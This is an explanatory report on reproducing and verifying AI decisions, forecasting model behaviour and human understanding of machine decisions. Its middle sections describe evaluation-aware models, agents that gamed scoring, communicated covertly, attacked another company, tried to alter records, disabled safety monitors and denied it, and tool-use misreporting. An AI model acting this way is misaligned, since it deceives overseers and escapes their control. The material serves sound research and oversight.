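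If the log is incomplete, a small difference can stop the replay. For example, if the agent searches for "Lisbon flights Tuesday" in the replay instead of "flights to Lisbon on Tuesday", the log has no results for that search. Designers can avoid this by feeding the model its own recorded output and checking, one token at a time, whether it would have chosen the next recorded token. A mismatch then does not affect the rest of the check. Cankaya used this method to compare runs under different conditions.

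Designers who don't control the model may be unable to log everything needed to reproduce a decision. A company that rents access to a hosted model can record its own requests, the replies and the responses of its tools, but usually not the weights or the batch size. It can then reconstruct what the agent read and wrote, but can't recompute the decision. Anyone who wants to predict the agent's decisions by running a copy of it has the same problem.

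### Training the system again

Designers who have lost the weights might try to recover them by retraining the system on the same data. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so a different seed leads to different weights. Using the original seed helps, but rounding is a bigger problem in training than in use. According to Thinking Machines Lab, one calculation common in language-model training is much faster with atomic adds, whose order can vary between runs, and a widely used version that avoids them needs 40 per cent more arithmetic. Each adjustment to the weights also depends on earlier ones, so an early rounding difference can grow.

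Retraining usually produces a model that is about as accurate as the original, but it may make different decisions. *Observational Multiplicity* describes "predictive multiplicity" as competing models assigning conflicting predictions to the same individual. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often two models disagree. If each is right about 90 of the same 100 loan applicants, they could disagree on none of them, if they make the same ten mistakes, or on as many as 20, if they have no mistakes in common, because they disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong.

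Chance also enters through the data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats the outcomes in a training set as a single random draw. A borrower may have had a 30 per cent risk of defaulting, but the training data record only whether they defaulted. If a few such borrowers who defaulted had happened to repay, the lender would have trained an equally valid model that estimated a different risk for some new applicants.

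Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small variations in training medical AI models changed their predictions for individual patients, although the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. It concludes that the problem is pervasive. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, are less worried. They trained simple, interpretable models to predict whether prisoners would reoffend, and derived the lowest average agreement that any set of models could have on the same data. Models with similar performance agreed substantially more often than this minimum, even when their coefficients differed.

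The two results are compatible because the amount of disagreement depends on the data and the kind of model. But doing better than the worst case is a low standard. In the loan example, two models could disagree about ten applicants, well below the limit of 20, and those ten decisions would still depend on which model the lender happened to train.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the similarly accurate models assigns, so that nobody receives a high score just because of an arbitrary choice between models. The policy will also lower the scores of some people who go on to reoffend. Adding a model to the set can lower a person's score but never raise it, so the designers still have to decide, somewhat arbitrarily, how many models to include.

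Even if designers still have the original weights and can rerun a decision, retraining the model with different random seeds can show whether the decision depended on the seed. A lender could train its credit model 20 times this way and count how many of the models reject an applicant whom the original rejected. If all 20 do, the result doesn't depend on the seed. If only 11 do, the original decision depended largely on the seed, even if the lender can repeat it exactly. This test is cheap for a small credit model but prohibitively expensive for a language model that cost many millions of dollars to train.

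### Proving to an outsider which model ran

The applicant cannot rerun the lender's model, and she may doubt that the lender used it at all. Kroll and colleagues observe that publishing a rule does not remove this doubt, because people can still wonder whether anybody applied it to their case. Customers of hosted language models have a similar problem. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that they receive only text and cannot tell which model produced it, whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised, or whether the reply was cut short.

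Kroll and colleagues wanted organisations to be able to prove that they decide every case by the same rule, fixed in advance, without publishing the rule. They proposed two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A lender, for example, runs its secret credit model through a standard mathematical procedure and publishes the resulting short code. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the lender cannot later produce a different model that matches the code. If a court demands the model, the judge can use the code to check that it is the one the lender committed to.

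The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender publishes commitments to its model, the applicant's data and the decision. It then proves that the committed model, applied to that data, gives that decision. The applicant learns that the lender used the committed model on her data, but nothing about how the model works.

Random choices need extra care because a dishonest official running a lottery could try thousands of seeds and keep one that makes a friend win, and the proof would still be valid. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest taking the seed from a source the official does not control, such as a public dice roll or the random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes.

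Checking a proof that a calculation was done correctly can be much quicker than repeating the calculation. Roughly speaking, the operator encodes a record of the whole calculation so that one false step would change a large part of the encoded record. The checker then examines a few randomly chosen places in it and will almost certainly notice an error.

Producing the proof takes a lot of computing time. Solberg, whose own system is Sable, reports that in 2025 a system called zkGPT took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured another system, DeepProve, at about 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one, with only 16 tokens of text. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an older system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion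 weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, works with a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick. *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a rival method, quotes FlashProve's times.

| System | Size of model | Text covered | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | one run of the model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, 16 billion active | one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 seconds | about 21 seconds |
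| Sable | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their times are only roughly comparable. According to Solberg, FlashProve hides the weights, but it does not check sampling and by default verifies only one token of a reply. Sable verifies the whole reply, including the random choices, but its proofs leak information about the weights. Someone who collected about 20,000 proofs could reconstruct a secret model, so for now Sable suits only models whose weights are public.

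According to Solberg, a Sable proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the original calculation. A lender making 10,000 such decisions a day would pay $640 a day to prove them all and need about 11 GPUs running around the clock. That is affordable for loans but probably not for casual chat. The lender could save most of the money by keeping a replay log and proving only disputed decisions.

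Using proofs also reduces accuracy. A proof needs an exact definition of the calculation, and the usual rounded arithmetic does not provide one, because its results depend on the batch size and the hardware. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so batch size no longer affects the result. But for one of the models Solberg tested, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's at only 86.3 per cent of positions. For two other models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the provider has to serve that version to customers.

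Methods that need less computation offer less assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one in which the operator commits to all the intermediate numbers in milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but any single check can miss an error elsewhere in the network. With *Maverick*, the server does no extra work. The customer's computer checks the server's multiplications as the reply arrives, and for Llama 4 it stores 3.3 gigabytes of data instead of the model's 400.

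An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can rerun the model under the recorded conditions instead of relying on a cryptographic proof. This takes about as much computation as the original run. Cankaya considers inspectors who monitor an agreement between rival countries to restrain AI development. If the inspectors accept approximate matches, a cheating operator can blame rounding for small differences, and could even use them to send out hidden messages. If the inspectors require exact matches, the operator can no longer blame rounding.

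An outsider cannot learn from either method which model is behind a commitment. If the weights are public, anyone can compute the commitment and compare. If they are secret, the proof shows only that the provider used the same weights as before, and customers must still trust the provider or an auditor that the weights belong to the model they are paying for.

### Repeating a mistake

If a clerk enters an applicant's income as 5,000 instead of 50,000 and the lender's model refuses the loan, replaying the decision will produce the same refusal. A cryptographic proof of the refusal will also be valid, because the model did produce that decision from that input. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can show whether an organisation applied its rule consistently, but not whether the rule is good or based on sound reasoning.

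A replay only gives the designers the same intermediate numbers again, so it does not explain the decision, but they can use it for experiments. If they correct the mistyped income, change nothing else and get an approval, they know that the typing error caused the refusal. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a lender could even prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different.

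Such a proof would not rule out discrimination. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. If a lender's staff turned down women who would have repaid, a model trained on their decisions may learn to reject people with career breaks. It could then treat a man and a woman with identical records the same way and still refuse far more women than it should.

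## How well can developers forecast what their systems will do?

Developers can forecast a model's average performance over a large body of text very accurately before they finish training it. Exam scores are harder to forecast, and answers to particular questions are harder still. Rare behaviour is the hardest to forecast, and it may do the most harm. When OpenAI tried to forecast how often ChatGPT would misbehave after release, most of its estimates were within a factor of five of the actual rate. But OpenAI did not foresee that about 700 of its own agents would join an attack on another company's computers in July 2026.

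### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing texts, and its loss measures how badly it does so. For each token in a text, the training program calculates the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The result is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for a half and 4.6 for a hundredth. The loss is the average of these results over the whole text.

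Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training, and a formula that describes the fall is known as a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the amount of computation and L(C) is the final loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that remains however much computation the developers use, since nobody can always guess the next word of a text.

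Developers find a, b and c by training several small models and choosing the values that best fit the models' losses. Suppose a = 2, b = −0.05 and c = 1, and C measures computation as a multiple of the smallest model's. The smallest model then has a loss of 3. Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11 per cent of the loss above 1, so the formula predicts a loss of 2.26 for a model with 10,000 times as much computation.

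Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's engineers forecast its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. They fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and they used no partial results from GPT-4 itself. The forecast was highly accurate. The engineers wanted such forecasts because they could not feasibly try out many settings on a model of that size. They needed methods that behaved predictably as models grew.

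A loss is an average over a great many tokens, so it is easier to predict than the details behind it, but it also reveals little about them. Suppose a skill matters for only one token in 100,000, and learning it raises the probability a model gives those tokens from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The model's loss falls by less than 0.00005. Nobody would notice such a small change in a forecast of the loss, even if developers urgently wanted to know about the skill.

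### Benchmark scores and sudden abilities

Developers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack but which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples. Scores on such tasks stay at the level of random guessing for one model after another, then rise well above it.

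Such a jump is hard to forecast because, if every small model scores no better than chance, their scores don't indicate when a larger one will succeed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is a poor way to predict these abilities.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the marking scheme. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the marker gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. If errors are independent, the score depends on the accuracy of each token as follows:

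| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct, and errors on each token are independent. A model that improves from 50 to 70 per cent accuracy on each token has learned a lot, but its score rises only from about 0.1 to 3 per cent. A later improvement from 90 to 99 per cent raises the score from about 35 to 90 per cent. The ability may therefore seem to appear suddenly to someone who sees only the scores, even if the probability of getting each token right has risen steadily.

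*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this explanation with models saved at intervals during training. It scored their answers to MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, in three ways: the usual share of correct answers, the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so a lower score is better and partial progress counts. With four options, a model that gives each one 25 per cent scores 0.75, and one that gives 70 per cent to the right answer and 10 per cent to each of the others scores 0.12.

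On all three measures, performance improved markedly only after the training loss fell below a certain level. How answers are scored therefore explains some jumps, but apparently not all of them. If an ability appears at a particular loss, developers could use a scaling law, which forecasts the loss, to forecast when the ability will appear. But they can only find the threshold by studying a model that has already passed it, so the method does not work for the first model with a new ability, when they would most like a warning.

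A smooth underlying measure is also of limited help to forecasters, because users need the whole answer to be right. In the table above, a developer who forecasts 90 per cent accuracy for each token when the true figure is 95 per cent has made a small error, but the forecast for the complete task will be 35 per cent instead of 60.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30 to 40 per cent, but raises that of one wrong answer from 25 to 45 per cent. The larger model will get the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) suggests designing new tests whose scores follow predictably from scale. Such tests would make forecasting easier, but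 developers would still want to know about abilities that are hard to measure.

People also disagree about what the sudden improvements consist of. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that found the supposed new abilities result from a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (a model's use of examples in its prompt). If they are right, a score depends partly on how the tester words the prompt, so a forecast based on one prompt may fail for another.

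### Answers to particular questions

Developers who correctly forecast that a model will score 80 per cent on a test may still not know which questions it will get wrong. To predict its answer to a particular question without running it, they need some idea of how it generalises.

People seem to be worse at predicting how language models will perform than how other people will. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants saw how a person or model answered one question, then predicted whether the same person or model would answer another correctly. When they expected a correct answer, they were right more often about people than about models. Their confidence was also a less reliable guide to the models' performance than to people's. Perhaps they assumed that solving a hard problem means being able to solve an easy one of the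 same kind, which is sensible for people but not always for models.

Researchers have studied whether a model's own explanations help others predict its behavior, a property called simulatability. In a typical test, a predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer an altered version of the question. The researchers compare the predictor's accuracy with and without the model's explanation of its first answer.

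Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They altered each question, for instance by replacing a word with a near-synonym or adding a relevant fact. A weaker and a stronger language model then predicted the answers of three other models. Those models' self-explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15.

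Accuracy without explanations was low, however. On the questions with an added fact, the stronger predictor was right 62.7 per cent of the time, its best result without an explanation for any kind of alteration. The weaker one was right 40.5 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, probably because predictors could decline to guess if they thought the first answer gave them too little information. Some of the improvement with explanations may therefore come from predictors guessing more often rather than more accurately. Human volunteers also predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately when they saw its explanations.

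Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Most of the cases came from real records. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease from details such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure. Five other models then predicted its verdict on a second patient who differed in at most two of those details. The first model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

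A gain of ten points means more if there was little room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues therefore also divided the gain by the predictors' error rate without explanations:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

By this measure, the explanations delivered between 11 and 36.5 per cent of the possible improvement. If the largest gain and the largest share belong to the same model, the predictors were wrong about that model 30 per cent of the time without explanations and 19 per cent with them. Even 19 per cent is a high error rate for predicting a yes-or-no answer about a case so similar to one they had already seen.

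Some explanations made the predictions worse. For each model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to let the car drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who took that principle at face value would have predicted the same choice after the researchers swapped the men and the women, but GPT-5.2 then chose to swerve.

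*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that when the predictor in these experiments is a language model, it can bypass the explanations it receives. For example, it might answer the altered question itself and assume the other model will agree. This works well as long as the two models have similar training, but it does not show that anyone could follow the explanation. Mayne and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing accuracy with and without explanations. They also found that a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

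### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

A mistake that a model makes in a fifth of cases will show up in almost any test. Suppose instead that a model does something dangerous in response to one query in a million. The chance of seeing this at least once in a test of 10,000 queries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If a model does something dangerous about once in a million queries, its developers will probably not see it happen during testing. Once the model has answered a billion queries, it will have done it about 1,000 times. Popular models receive a billion queries in a day or less.

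In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a way to forecast rare failures from tests in which none occurs. Because a model's replies are sampled, it may refuse a request 999 times and comply the thousandth time. The researchers call the probability that a query produces the bad behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Developers can measure it by sampling many replies to the same query, or sometimes from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence.

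Some queries have much higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones cause much of the danger. A larger set of queries is likely to include worse ones. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line for high scores when one plots its logarithm:

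log S(ψ) = −kψ + m

The researchers fit k and m to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to scores too rare to appear in it. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 2:

| Worst query in | Elicitation probability p | −log₁₀ p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3 |
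| 10,000 | about 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | about 0.18 | 0.75 |

A developer who sends each of 1,000 queries once will almost certainly see no failure, because even the worst query fails only once in a thousand attempts. But the trend suggests that 100,000 queries will include one that fails about once in six attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but they were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, so some errors must have been very large. A simpler method, which assumes the scores follow a bell curve, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the danger 72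 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

The new method was more accurate than the bell curve at forecasting how many queries would exceed a set level of danger. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A factor of six or seven is a large error by engineering standards, but a developer may still be able to use such a forecast to judge whether to expect one failure a month or thousands.

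In a more realistic trial, the researchers sampled actual replies from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The method correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. They also applied it to multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 sets of background instructions. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, though Jones and colleagues caution that a model may act differently when it isn't given two options to choose from.

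A system can be dangerous even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful reply. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 per cent. Developers who look only for the most effective attack will miss this risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast it separately.

The researchers tested the method only on sets of queries up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive. They expect the trend to continue, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending it across a factor of a million. The method also assumes that later queries resemble those in the test, but people who want to misuse a model will study its refusals and change their approach, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

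### Forecasting from real conversations

Researchers at OpenAI dealt with part of the second problem by testing new models on what users had actually written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the following procedure:

1. Take a random sample of users' conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
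2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it has used.
4. Take the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast for after release.

After the release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations that users had with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. Most of the forecasts were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after that model's release.

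When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. Where both were available, the new method was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual test 54 per cent, little better than chance.

The estimated rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the true ones. Across all forecasts, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates might also achieve a high correlation.

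Williams and colleagues compared their method with that simple forecast. For GPT-5.4, their estimate was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they found no evidence that it was better overall. It did better on the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8. So the method is most useful when a new model differs from the old one, which is when developers most need a forecast. However, they don't know beforehand which rates will change.

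The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the error to differences between their simulation and the software real users had. They calculated that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

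Outsiders can use the method too, with less accuracy. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private records with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method is still useful to an auditor who has no access to a company's records.

This method can still miss rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is about 10 per cent. They also searched real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, but only for kinds that occurred in at least about 0.003 per cent of conversations. A new problem just below that limit could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

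Agents pose a different difficulty because letting an unreleased one act on real systems might cause the very damage developers want to forecast. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. With the basic simulator, a model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the project's code and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing. But the simulation covered coding work that employees had already given to an earlier agent, and the records help less if the new agent takes very different steps.

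### Tests that models recognise

Even a test with realistic questions can mislead developers if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, just as a restaurant inspection can mislead if the cooks recognise the inspector.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own sessions into tests and real use. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of sessions from conventional tests, and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled the simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real conversations.

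A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the test, so the researchers also looked at the reasoning the model wrote before it replied. In tests for deception and cheating, between 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of samples contained an explicit statement that this was a test, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. The model reasoned in some way about how people were overseeing or grading it in 62 to 76 per cent of the test samples, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. They also found that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in the tests than in the simulated conversations.

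Models can also become more likely to recognise tests as they are trained. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. If a model behaves better in tests after such a run, its developers may be unable to tell whether it has improved or has become better at spotting tests.

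Using real conversations helps for now, but Williams and colleagues rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and they warn that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions. If they do, forecasts based on that reasoning will be too optimistic.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests in which its agents were supposed to work alone. Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at the company. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models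 and data.

Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by accident. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway and soon found out how to obtain the expected answers, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. According to the investigators, the main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn more about the scoring program. A forecaster who knew how OpenAI scored the test would have seen no reason for the agents to attack anybody. To predict the attack, the forecaster would also have needed to know about the agents' false assumption.

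Even someone who knew that an attack had taken place could misjudge how and why it happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators lists five things she had misjudged before she saw the records. She had thought that a few agents acted separately and that they wanted to steal the answers. She had not expected them to communicate so much, to be willing to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to try to alter the records of what they had done.

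OpenAI had some warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had published a report in May on 44 earlier incidents in which agents from several companies had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the wider implications "were not yet understood". When the company later reviewed its training records, it found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. Somebody who had put all this together might have forecast that agents would cheat and get around barriers, but it is much harder to forecast that hundreds of them would organise an attack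 on another company.

The forecasting methods above estimate how likely each query or conversation is to go wrong and treat them as separate events, so they were not designed for agents that influence one another. If each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside company, the expected number of attackers is about one. If the agents can read one another's messages, the first attacker may recruit others, and the number could be far higher. Tests of single agents don't measure how strongly agents influence one another.

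Establishing what happened was hard even afterwards. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

In September OpenAI disclosed six more reports of behaviour it called unexpected or concerning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. On 20 October it reported that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding work earlier that month, and that one of them had then denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company did not yet have a "satisfying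 explanation" and was still trying to determine whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might prevent a repeat if the agents were overzealous, but if they tend to evade monitoring, developers would have to expect similar behaviour even in tasks where nothing in the instructions could prompt it.

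## Can people understand a decision that a machine can compute?

People can understand a machine's decision if it has an explanation that they can remember and work through in their heads. For some decisions nobody has such an explanation, even when the machine is simple and never makes a mistake. In 1977 two chess masters repeatedly failed to beat a program that looked up its endgame moves in a table, and the program's author could not tell them its strategy. Players have since explained much of what the table does, and four grandmasters have learned some of the ideas behind the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays the whole game. Explanations of language models are much less complete.

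### Thompson's table

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote a program for the chess ending in which one player has a king and queen and the other has a king and rook. He had a computer work backwards to find the best move in each of about four million positions, and stored the results in a table. When the program had the rook, it looked up the position and played the move that delayed defeat the longest.

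With best play, the side with the queen wins from all but a few starting positions, and masters could ordinarily count on winning. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two masters to try: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Michie and Johnston report in *The Creative Computer* (1984) that neither could win, even after many attempts, although every position they faced was winning.

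Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the rook needs the king's protection from the queen. Thompson's program separated them again and again. Berliner and Day wanted to know why, but the table contained only moves, and the answer to every question was "It's in the table". ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes a tournament in New Jersey where top players were just as surprised. They called the win "quite easy" and then repeatedly failed to achieve it.

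The table also held the best moves for the queen. With a copy of it, Berliner and Day could have won every game and predicted each of the program's replies, but they would still have had no idea what the defensive moves were for.

### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought the table was hard to understand because it relied so heavily on memory. It gives people too little information. A program could instead rely on calculation, storing only the rules of chess and searching every continuation to the end of the game. Anyone who knows the rules can see why this method works, but nobody can carry it out in their head. If a master asked why the program had chosen a move, it could print the whole search, but that might cover a hundred million positions, which is more information than a person can take in.

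Michie and his co-author Rory Johnston collected rough figures for human ability. By their figures, a person can hold seven items in short-term memory and make 18 simple mental distinctions a second. Thompson's chess machine Belle examined several million positions for each move. A person judging five million positions at 18 a second would need more than three days without sleep, and would have forgotten nearly all of them by the end.

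Between the two extremes lies what Michie called the "human window", a narrow range of programs that need no more memory or calculation than a person can supply. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe it as an overlap. A program is human-intelligible if its method makes sense to people, and human-executable if a person could carry it out. Programs in the human window are both. Here are four ways to play Thompson's ending:

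| Program | How it chooses a move | Does the method make sense to people? | Could a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Looks up the position among four million | No | Yes, with a printed copy |
| Full search | Follows every continuation to the end of the game | Yes | No |
| Rules for moves | Recognises the type of position and plays the move for that type | Yes, if the types make sense | Yes, if there are few enough types |
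| Rules for goals | Recognises the type of position, picks an intermediate goal and searches for a way to reach it | Yes | Yes, if there are few enough goals |

Intermediate goals save much calculation. Suppose each player always has ten possible moves and the win takes 12 moves, counting both sides. A full search covers 10¹² lines of play. If the player divides the win into three goals, each four moves after the last, three searches of 10⁴ lines are enough, for a total of 30,000. That is still too many for a person, but chess players ignore most of the possible moves. Too many goals would be as bad as too few, because nobody could remember them all.

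Not every task has a human window. A table of N yes-or-no answers can be filled in 2ᴺ ways, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻²⁰ rules can be written in fewer than N − 20 binary digits. So fewer than one table in a million has a rule more than 20 digits shorter than the table itself. A typical table is a list of facts with no much shorter rule for people to understand.

The tables people care about are seldom typical. Thompson's chess table has a very short description, because the rules of chess and an instruction to search determine every entry. But using that description requires the full search, which no person can carry out. An explanation has to be quick to use as well as short. Nim has such an explanation in the rule about writing the piles in binary.

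### How players explained the table

Players eventually explained much of Thompson's table. According to *Mark Rubery Chess*, Belle faced the American grandmaster Walter Browne in 1978 and survived for 50 moves, after which the rules allow a draw. With best play, Browne could have won the rook or given checkmate within 31 moves. He then studied the ending and won a rematch from a different position, capturing the rook on the 50th move.

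The grandmaster John Nunn later divided the win into four phases. The attacker first brings up the king and drives the enemy king towards the edge of the board. The attacker then has to break down three barriers that the defender can form with the rook, first on the fourth rank (row) from that edge, then on the third and finally on the second. The third-rank defence is the hardest. To break it, the attacker must move the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board, and players are unlikely to find this move unless they already know it. Learning how to win from two key positions is enough to deal with this defence.

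Players can also explain why the program separated its king and rook, which broke a rule that Berliner and Day trusted. A rook far from its king is usually vulnerable to a fork, in which the queen checks the king and attacks the rook with the same move. Players now know some exceptions. For example, the rook can avoid forks if it is on the same diagonal as the attacking king, at least three squares away.

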